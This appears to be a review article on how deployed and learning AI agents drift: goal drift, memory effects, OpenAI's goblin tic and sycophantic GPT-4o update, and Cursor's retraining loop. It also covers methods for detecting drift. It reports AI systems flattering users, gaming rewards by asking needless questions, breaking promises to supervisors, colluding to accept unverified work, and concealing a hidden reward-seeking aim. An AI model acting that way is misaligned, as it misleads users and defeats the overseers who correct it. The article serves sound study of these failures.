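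The drift score compares the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks serving its goal with and without pressure. If pressure lowers that share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal of profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only that goal and ignore emissions reduced drift substantially. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

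In another version, agents first had to pursue profit as a means to their real goal of reducing emissions, and then switch to the goal itself. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they kept pursuing profit after it ended. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with an increasing tendency to continue patterns already in the context as it got longer.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Of the models tested, only the old GPT-4o mini drifted under the original pressure. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters and let each of the other models continue it for 10 more.

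Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further in the wrong direction. Models that reason before they answer resisted this drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the inherited record included a long phase of pursuing the means, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

Many of the models that failed could identify the right goal. In the version where the goal switched, they put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though it could also be a reluctance to undo a predecessor's decisions. Some of this behavior came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt said that the budget included existing holdings.

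An agent's own history can have the same effect. When the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude switched to the new one.

These results depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from an inherited record. The main stock-trading test used just one run by GPT-4o mini, and a different record might have had a weaker or stronger effect.

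For the shop, this means that replacing a drifting agent with a better model may not fix the problem. If the new model reads the old agent's records, it may adopt a fault it would never have developed on its own. Copies that share a memory could pass a fault to each other in the same way.

### Repeating a call that just failed

Models that continue patterns may also repeat actions that have never worked. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this on six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model saw a task, an incorrect tool call and the resulting error message. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write the incorrect call before and after seeing it fail.

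The failure made the models more likely to repeat the call. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they produced exactly that call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message slightly encouraged repetition in tool use and slightly discouraged it in program repair.

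This loosely resembles the model of human habit in which performing an action strengthens it whether or not a reward follows. But Gumaan wrote the failed calls, so the models were copying text they had been given, not repeating their own choices. The experiment also measured the effect of one failure instead of a tendency that builds up over hundreds of repetitions.

The effect may be weak in the much larger models that companies deploy. Larger models copied less than smaller ones from the same family, and two of the six models never reproduced the failed call exactly. A line fitted to the results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate because it ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out.

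Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat itself didn't reduce the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because a model with no record of its mistake tends to repeat it when it faces the same situation.

### Stale and corrupted records

An agent can also seem to have a new preference when it is only acting on old information. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) uses "state drift" for cases in which the current fact is in the prompt but the agent acts on an outdated version. On one existing test, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong even when given all the evidence it needed. Two judge models attributed 16 of those errors to state drift.

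Fan and colleagues then built 234 long conversations in which facts change. In some, the old value was stated more prominently than its replacement. In others, a wrong value came up more often than the right one, or the agent had to recalculate a figure after one of its inputs changed.

Suppose the shop decides that refunds now need a manager's approval. The agent's memory contains one note about the new rule and 30 records of refunds given without approval. If the agent keeps giving refunds without approval, it may be following the old records, or it may have come to favor refunds. The shop could check by removing the outdated records or marking them as replaced. If the agent was following old information, it should then stop giving unapproved refunds.

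Fan and colleagues gave six existing memory and retrieval systems a software layer that tracks which facts are current, and accuracy rose by 32 to 67 percentage points. By comparing the layer with added text of the same length, they attributed 15 to 32 of those points to the tracking itself. So at least some of these errors come from how the software organizes its records and can be explained without a change in preference.

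Records can also become wrong. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, describes facts that become distorted through repeated summarizing, false records planted by attackers, and poor routines that an agent reinforces by reusing them. Summaries could easily produce drift toward a correlated feature. For example, "The customer was happy with a refund because we had lost the parcel" might become "customers are happy with refunds," which omits the reason the refund worked.

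Lam and colleagues suggest letting old records fade. In the formula they adopt, a record's weight is

e^(−(t/η)^κ),

where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it, and η and κ set the speed and shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a record that the agent hasn't used for 60 days has a weight of 0.14, and one that it used yesterday has a weight of 0.97. This would clear out forgotten records, but a misleading note about refunds that the agent reads every day would never fade.

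### What deleting the memory would change

In most of these experiments, deleting the memory should remove the behavior. Shao and colleagues found no harmful choices in their 40 cases when the memory was empty, and their coding agent refused nearly every malicious request when it didn't have its stored strategies. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to their goal when they started without an inherited record. The weights never changed, so the underlying models can't have acquired a new preference. But deletion only restores the model's original behavior, including its mistakes, as Gumaan's result shows.

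A separate question is whether an agent prefers a feature while it has its memory, meaning that it would give up reward to get the feature. The shop could test this by changing only the ratings in the agent's memory, so that refunds appear to earn terrible ones. The agent should then stop giving refunds unless it prefers them to good ratings. Shao and colleagues didn't report such a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation, that refunds had the highest success rate, suggests that it would have stopped, although a model's stated reasons aren't always the real ones.

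The agent described by Li and colleagues would also become less likely to give refunds, because its memory affects its choices only through the average returns. But if the shop's agent reads a written note before every chat, such as "always apologize first", with no score attached, it may keep apologizing after apologies have stopped earning good ratings. It would then be giving up reward to apologize, and by this definition the agent and its note together would have a preference.

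Deletion may also come too late, because if the shop has already used the agent's chats to train its next model, the new model may have learned the habit of giving refunds. Deletion would also erase whatever else the agent had learned. The coding agent's memory, for example, weakened its refusals but also raised the share of software problems it solved from 46% to 60%.

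## What has been observed in deployed systems

In three well-documented cases, two from OpenAI and one from Cursor, it is fairly clear what changed but much less clear why. This is because a company that notices a change in a released product usually has only its logs, and it publishes only some of what they contain. In an experiment, researchers can rerun an agent with an empty memory, or train a second copy on different rewards, and compare the two. The changes in the OpenAI cases also followed updates that developers made between releases, so neither case shows an agent drifting by itself.

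### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. The company didn't find the numbers alarming at the time.

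A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions. In the earlier calculation, a trait whose odds grew by 10% per round would reach that level in about 11 rounds. But a word count can't establish a tic, because more people may have started asking about fantasy games. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the reply needs, and recommends comparing its frequency with its frequency in similar texts. When OpenAI later searched for other suspicious animal words, most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

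Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality used a hidden prompt that told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise." Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin," so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

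People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask different questions, so this comparison alone doesn't show that training was the cause. OpenAI then avoided this problem by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's replies to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than those that didn't in 76.2% of the datasets.

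That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The replies may also have differed in more than one word. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and those may have raised its score. In either case, training reinforced the word "goblin" because it was correlated with higher reward.

### From one personality to the next model

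OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt. But it found that, over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions went from 1% to 10% of replies with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both would be tenfold increases, although few users would notice the second.

*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" rose by 3,881.4% (about 40-fold) under ChatGPT's Nerdy personality and fell by 3.2% under the default one. If those figures are right, the habit had spread in training samples but had not yet changed what most users saw, and it is unclear why. The spread became obvious with GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned such creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

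OpenAI explains the spread as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the replies that the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those replies for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

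The evidence is better for some steps than for others. The comparison of scores supports the second step, and the tracking of mentions supports the third. For the fourth, OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin," as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The fifth step is inferred from GPT-5.5 having the habit.

In Roe and colleagues' experiments, copying a model's text rarely strengthened a trait unless training also included a preference. In OpenAI's loop, the Nerdy reward is that preference. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, so it may have received both the faulty reward and the goblin-filled examples. Training a version with only one of them would show how much each contributed, but OpenAI hasn't described such a version.

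A small-scale version of that comparison would require few resources. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training examples that the small model Qwen3-4B wrote under a similar nerdy prompt, all of which mention a goblin. Researchers could train one copy of a model on examples like these and another on goblin-free answers to the same questions, then apply the same reward to both.

More than one of the five meanings of drift applies here. When OpenAI added the Nerdy reward to ChatGPT's training, the overall process began to score a feature it hadn't scored before, which is signal change made by people. Nothing suggests that the Nerdy reward itself changed, and it may well have favored creature words from the start. The spread of these words to replies without the prompt looks more like value transfer, since those replies received no Nerdy reward. It could equally be a habit, in which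 any mention of a small, annoying bug triggers the word "gremlin". The earlier test of removing the usual trigger could help distinguish the two.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Creature mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 after the retirement, but the drop is weak evidence that the model itself changed, because mentions would fall by about 66% with no change to the weights if Nerdy's users moved to other personalities and got ordinary replies.

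The fixes to training came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added a line to the agent's instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the line, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for cases where they are clearly relevant. Such an instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention these creatures again.

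### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind many ChatGPT conversations. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT's models. Developers tested many small changes separately and then combined the promising ones. During reinforcement learning, they scored each reply with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited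 sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

Changes that are harmless separately can do this in combination. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so suppose that the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and that each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If developers add one new signal with a weight of 0.2, the honest reply still wins by

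0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14.

If they add both, the difference becomes

0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02,

and training starts to favor flattery. A developer who tested either signal alone would have seen the model remain honest.

The combined update passed OpenAI's tests before release. The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among other things, but none of the offline tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given a new version with those of other users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it.

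The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please its raters would do well on such a test whether or not its advice had improved.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on tests. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

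On the night of Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI responded to what it had seen in early use by changing the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior or personality problems even when A/B results look good.

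OpenAI's sycophantic model update is the clearest example of signal change in a released product. The reward process began to score agreeableness more favorably, and the model became more agreeable. Returning to the old version removed the problem, so something in the update must have caused it, but the comparison can't identify which part. To isolate the effect of the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI would have to train a version with every change except that signal. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. It also reports that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

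### A coding model that trains on its users

Cursor's coding model, Composer, comes closer to an agent that changes while in use, because the company retrained it on users' responses as often as every five hours. Engineers built the retraining loop and could stop it, but nobody chose what the model would learn in a given cycle. Cursor has since changed its name to Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, November 30).

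Jackson and colleagues wanted to train on real users because a simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully but can't copy the programmer. They kept the cycle short so that the data came from the version being trained, which lets engineers see roughly where each change is leading. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

In Cursor's A/B test, Composer 1.5 responded 10.3% faster, and the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. The second result is hard to interpret because a model can raise this share by avoiding difficult edits. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits, of which 60 are safe and have a 90% chance of staying, and 40 are risky and have a 50% chance. On average, 54 + 20 = 74 of them stay, or 74%. If the model asks a question in place of half the risky edits, 54 + 10 = 64 out of 80 stay. The rate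 rises to 80%, although users end up with ten fewer lasting edits.

Composer did learn to avoid risky edits by asking questions, though Jackson and colleagues don't connect this with the A/B result. A simple reward shows why. Let an edit earn 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and let a question earn 0. An edit with probability p of being kept is then worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

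which is less than a question whenever p is below 0.5. Users want some questions, since a vague request calls for one. But a question never costs anything under this reward, however many the model has already asked. If each question cost 0.2, editing would be the better choice for any p above 0.4. Jackson and colleagues describe the flaw in their own reward in similar terms, as an incentive that "never reverses," and write that editing would have fallen steeply if they had left it alone.

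The broken tool calls had a different cause. Users presumably disliked getting no result, but the engineers' software discarded those examples before training, so the users' dislike had no effect on the model.

These two episodes are best described as reward hacking that developed in use, and none of the five meanings of drift fits them well. The reward signal was flawed before the model exploited it, and it did not change until the engineers repaired it. Training during deployment produced the wrong behavior, whereas a late-revealed error would already have been present in the released model.

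A control group would have helped here too. Cursor could have kept an old version running for a small share of users. If that version's editing rate had also fallen, the cause would have been a change in what people asked for. Without that comparison, the main evidence that training caused the fall is that the editing rate stabilized after the engineers changed the reward.

### Whether real users prevent cheating

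Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, since every step from collecting data to computing the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that a model will find it harder to get away with cheating there than in a simulation, where cheating earns a higher score and there is no outside check. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. In their view, if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each attempt to cheat helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

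The argument depends on that condition, which the GPT-4o case did not meet. Users who tried the sycophantic model responded favorably, which counted in favor of releasing it. They had no reason to complain about replies that pleased them, so the flattery did not show up as a problem in their ratings.

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they are harder to please with a bad answer than someone asking whether to quit a job, who has no comparable check. But Jackson and colleagues write that Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that surfaced a week later would probably have come too late to affect that feedback. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but more informative, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

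Their argument gets some support from what happened after GPT-4o's release. Within two days, OpenAI had learned from early usage, including user feedback, what its tests had missed. Perhaps most people liked the new replies slightly more while a small minority found them disturbing. The average result of a small trial would hide that minority, but among hundreds of millions of users it would be a very large number of people. People still had to read the complaints, because the reward signal alone would have kept favoring the flattery.

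The same was true at Cursor, where engineers caught the needless questions through monitoring. A fault that annoys live users is less likely to persist, provided that their annoyance gets into the data and somebody looks at it. Users offer little protection against a fault they like, and they could easily like an apology given in place of a solution.

### Feeds that learn from clicks

Social media feeds have learned from their users for much longer than chatbots have, and outside researchers have audited these feeds. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for two minutes. Engagement is usually a sign of interest, but it can also be a sign of anger.

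*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference among 806 American Twitter users, recruited over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, which were presented in random order. The table gives the effect of the algorithm compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

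| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's A/B tests found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So users engaged more with the algorithm's feed even though they said they wanted its political tweets less. This is strong evidence of a gap between engagement and what it was supposed to measure, and unlike the company cases, it includes a comparison for every person.

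Milli and colleagues measured the gap at only one time, so their result isn't evidence of drift. They point out that the long-term effects could be larger, if people learn to write what the algorithm promotes, or could fade. The algorithm also influences which accounts people follow, so their comparison feed isn't fully independent of it.

In a newer study of X, Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users about their values and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to reflect their values, while posts that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate influence, and people often reply to posts that make them angry. The paper, as quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), describes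 "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment." But its central comparison, which Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) also describes, is between two feeds rather than between earlier and later versions of one feed. The comparison can support the existence of a gap and a plausible reason for it to grow, but it doesn't show that the gap grew.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed part of the explanation, saying that the component that predicted replies was the largest source of infuriating posts. The company then deliberately changed the scoring to correct this fault, which users' behavior had reinforced. It gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, and infuriating posts became about a tenth as common.

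Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tracked the feeds of 68 automated accounts for up to 16 days. In one experiment, accounts started with an interest in a single contested topic, then also watched and liked any cooking videos that TikTok showed them. The eight accounts interested in climate change saw only 6 videos on the subject in 15 days, and cooking took over their feeds. Those interested in vaccines saw 126 videos on their topic. Those interested in US politics saw 5,117, and the share of political videos in their feeds stayed high and fairly stable after the first day.

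Four other accounts watched political videos from both sides equally. Over nine days, their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). Pecher and colleagues caution that events in the news may explain some of this shift, and that an audit would have to run for months to establish a long-term trend.

Most of the change in such audits comes early. In Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, the feed began to favor a bot's interest after an average of about 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. A system that is learning a new user's tastes should do this. The bots' preferences were fixed, so changing preferences can't explain the result, but TikTok's estimate of what each bot would watch can change while its objective stays the same. None of the five meanings of drift applies. Researchers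 could look for a change in the objective by running identical bots again a year later, although TikTok would by then have different videos to show them.

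## Methods for detecting the drift

OpenAI and Cursor each noticed that a model's behavior had changed before they knew the cause. The shop could notice a similar change by counting apologies, but the count wouldn't show whether the reward signal, the agent's weights, its memory or its customers had changed. To find the cause, the shop needs to make comparisons. For example, it could compare the agent with an earlier copy or a copy that has no memory, or compare a reply with and without its apology.

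### A devaluation test for the support agent

In an outcome devaluation test, the shop would tell its agent that ratings no longer count. In a contingency degradation test, it would tell the agent that apologies no longer affect satisfaction. The second test is more precise because it gives the agent a reason to change only its apologies, whereas an agent that believes ratings don't count might put less effort into everything.

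The two tests can also give different results. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal could pass a devaluation test without planning ahead if it stores a forecast of what usually follows each action and combines this with what each outcome is worth now. Suppose an agent that works this way has learned that an apology leads to a good rating 60% of the time, and a good rating is worth 1, so the apology is worth 0.6. If good ratings become worthless, the apology's value drops to 0 at once. But if apologies stop producing good ratings, the stored 60% is out of date, and the agent keeps apologizing until it corrects the forecast.

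The shop could run the test about apologies as follows:

1. Make three copies of the agent, with learning switched off.
2. Write a few hundred test chats. In some, an apology is appropriate. In others, such as a question about gift cards, it is out of place.
3. Give one copy a notice that apologies now lower satisfaction. Give another the same notice about something else it does, such as using the customer's first name. Give the last copy no notice.
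4. Run all three on the test chats without any ratings, and count the apologies and the first names.
5. In separate runs, ask each copy how apologies affect satisfaction.

Most of these controls come from experiments on people. The notice should describe apologies as harmful, not just useless, much as Molinero and colleagues attached a penalty to pressing the key. The copy with the notice about first names shows whether a notice unrelated to apologies also makes the agent apologize less.

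The final question checks whether the agent took in the notice. After each block, Molinero and colleagues asked people whether pressing caused or prevented the coins, on a scale from 100 to −100. In their first experiment, the average answer for the most practiced shape fell from 47 in training to −26 in the test. People had noticed the change as a group, but the standard deviation in the test was 68, so many individuals probably hadn't. The shop should also check beforehand that its agent expects apologies to raise ratings. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues excluded 16 of their 123 participants because they hadn't learned which picture went with which reward.

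Suppose that in the gift-card chats, the copy without a notice apologizes 30% of the time, the copy with the notice about first names 28%, and the copy with the notice about apologies 9%. Then about 19 percentage points depended on the agent's belief that apologies please customers. The remaining 9% points to value transfer more than to habit, because nothing in a gift-card question should trigger an apology. (The exception would be an agent whose habit is to open every chat with one.)

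In people, habits show up mainly under time pressure. The nearest equivalent for an agent may be having to reply without reasoning first, but nobody seems to have checked whether that reveals habits in the same way.

### Tests on AI agents so far

Researchers have tried parts of this test on artificial agents, but nobody seems to have published a full version, with these controls, on an agent that learns while in use.

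In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), a simulated agent chose between pressing a lever, which had a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1, and leisure, which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped giving rewards. The researchers ran another 750 trials and then measured how often the agent still pressed. In one version, leisure also gained a 50% chance of an extra reward of 1, so the agent gave up that chance each time it pressed. Because the agent kept learning during the 750 trials, the test measured its behavior after relearning, whereas notifying a language model that a reward has changed tests its immediate response.

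An agent can also fail such a test for reasons other than habit or value transfer. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned from distorted rewards. When the researchers removed the distortion, some of the odd behavior vanished, but avoidance persisted because it kept the agents from having the experiences that would have corrected it.

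The agent may also fail to adapt because its ability is limited. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model that its developers trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and after trial 50 the better reward moved from one to the other. Over 32 runs, its choices shifted only weakly and with large variation, and in some runs they didn't shift at all. The shop would therefore need many runs, and evidence that its agent can adapt to a change of this kind when apologies aren't involved. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly gave its agent ordinary capability tests before drawing conclusions about the agent's goals.

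*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports the closest experiment on language-model agents. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, while the reward favored accepting the work anyway. Once a pair had begun to accept it, Cahyono saved their history and resumed from it under different conditions. The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

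| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are empty | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Cahyono changed the setup so that the agents could follow the rule, they immediately rejected faulty work about as reliably as fresh agents did. Cahyono thinks they had accepted it earlier because they had come to believe that a summary of the work was enough evidence. An experimenter who had only stopped the reward might have mistaken this belief for a habit or a preference for accepting.

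### Changing what a model believes about its reward

A notice in the prompt may be a poor test for a capable model, because the model may not believe the notice, or may recognize the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. A support agent might also read "apologies lower satisfaction" as an instruction to stop apologizing, and would then stop whether or not it had been apologizing to raise its ratings.

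In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs through training. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on fabricated documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader that scores the model's work rewards a certain behavior, while another party, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences were swapped. They measured reward-seeking by the difference in how often the two copies showed the behavior.

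Documents about the grader alone would not be enough, because a model might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. In an early trial with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that EU law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership must support the law.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish the job only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points.

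The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained, each to please a known party. It identified the right party in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users seemed to favor the grader slightly on three of the four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues came closest to repeating a contingency test over time, though they compared versions from training, before release. They found something like the opposite of value transfer, because the late version's behavior depended more on what it believed would earn reward. For the shop, one set of documents could describe a rating system that penalizes apologies and managers who welcome them, and the other set could reverse this. If the agent's apologies followed the rating system, it would be pursuing ratings. If they hardly changed, the cause could be value transfer or habit, but the agent might also have failed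 to recall the documents, as Højmark and colleagues saw in some tasks.

The method also takes a lot of work. The researchers needed about 4,600 documents for each party's preference, and they trained 36 copies of each o3 version for their tests of coding style alone. In an online discussion, one of them agreed that the method could probably measure sycophancy, but said that they had not explored such uses.

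### Scoring paired replies

Operators can check whether the reward signal has changed by testing their reward model on pairs of replies that differ only in the suspected feature. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a single keyword, "AI," this way. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model generated one reply with the word and a similar one without it. The reward model gave the replies containing the word an average score of 5.84, against 5.23 for the others, and scored them higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four reward models from other sources tended to score the replies without the word higher, so the bias probably came from this model's own training.

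It is hard to change only one feature of a reply, because the rewritten version may also be clearer or longer than the original. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this by rewriting twice. A language model first added the feature to a reply, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, so any general effect of rewriting applied to both.

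One study measured how often a model preferred the reply with more of a given feature, such as list formatting or flattery, and how often its choice differed from the majority of three human judges. Reward models preferred replies formatted as lists in 89.5% of pairs but disagreed with people in only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. Across all five features, the models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering reply in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models chose flattering replies about as often as people did, although they often disagreed with people about individual pairs.

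*DynaCF* (2026) adds a measure of whether a feature determines which reply a reward model prefers. Suppose the model gives a warm reply 2.0 and a rival reply 1.5, a margin of 0.5. If the warm reply scores only 1.2 after a neutral rewrite, the margin falls by 0.8 to −0.3, and the model now prefers the rival. When no valid rewrite exists for a pair, the method sets the sensitivity to zero, so a low sensitivity score can also mean that the test wasn't possible.

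Each of these audits examined a reward model at a single point in time. To detect signal change, the shop would write its pairs at release and score them again with every new reward model. Because retraining can change the scale of all the scores, the shop would also need to compare the effect of an apology with the effect of something else, such as a solution. Suppose that at release an apology adds 0.1 to a reply's score and a solution adds 2. If a later model adds 0.2 for the apology and 4 for the solution, only the scale has changed. If it adds 0.8 and 2, the apology has become eight times as important relative to the solution. People should also judge the pairs again, in case customers have come to care more about apologies.

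### Searching for features nobody suspected

A paired test can only check a feature that has already been proposed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for candidate features automatically. It takes 50 pairs of replies and proposes reasons why the reward model scored one reply in each pair higher. It keeps a reason only if people preferred the other reply and changing the proposed feature in either direction affects the scores as expected. A language model then merges and filters the remaining reasons.

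A sample of 50 pairs can easily lack a rare feature. If 2% of pairs contain it, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 do. The search also ignores any bias that people share with the reward model, so it might never find a bias toward apologies if customers enjoy them too. Researchers can still find new biases by hand, as Fein and colleagues did when they discovered that reward models favored the styles of particular language models and were affected by the order of answers.

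*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. The researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model, and three discovered its objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to prefer replies that exploited all but five of these biases. The finished model exploited those five as well, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just the specific behaviors it was trained to prefer. Finally, they trained it to deny this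 aim.

Automated questioning got the model to reveal its aim before it was trained to deny it, but almost never afterward. Two less direct methods also failed. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, which had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples in the original experiment. The other has it complete a text about "the assistant," which had done so in 11.4%.

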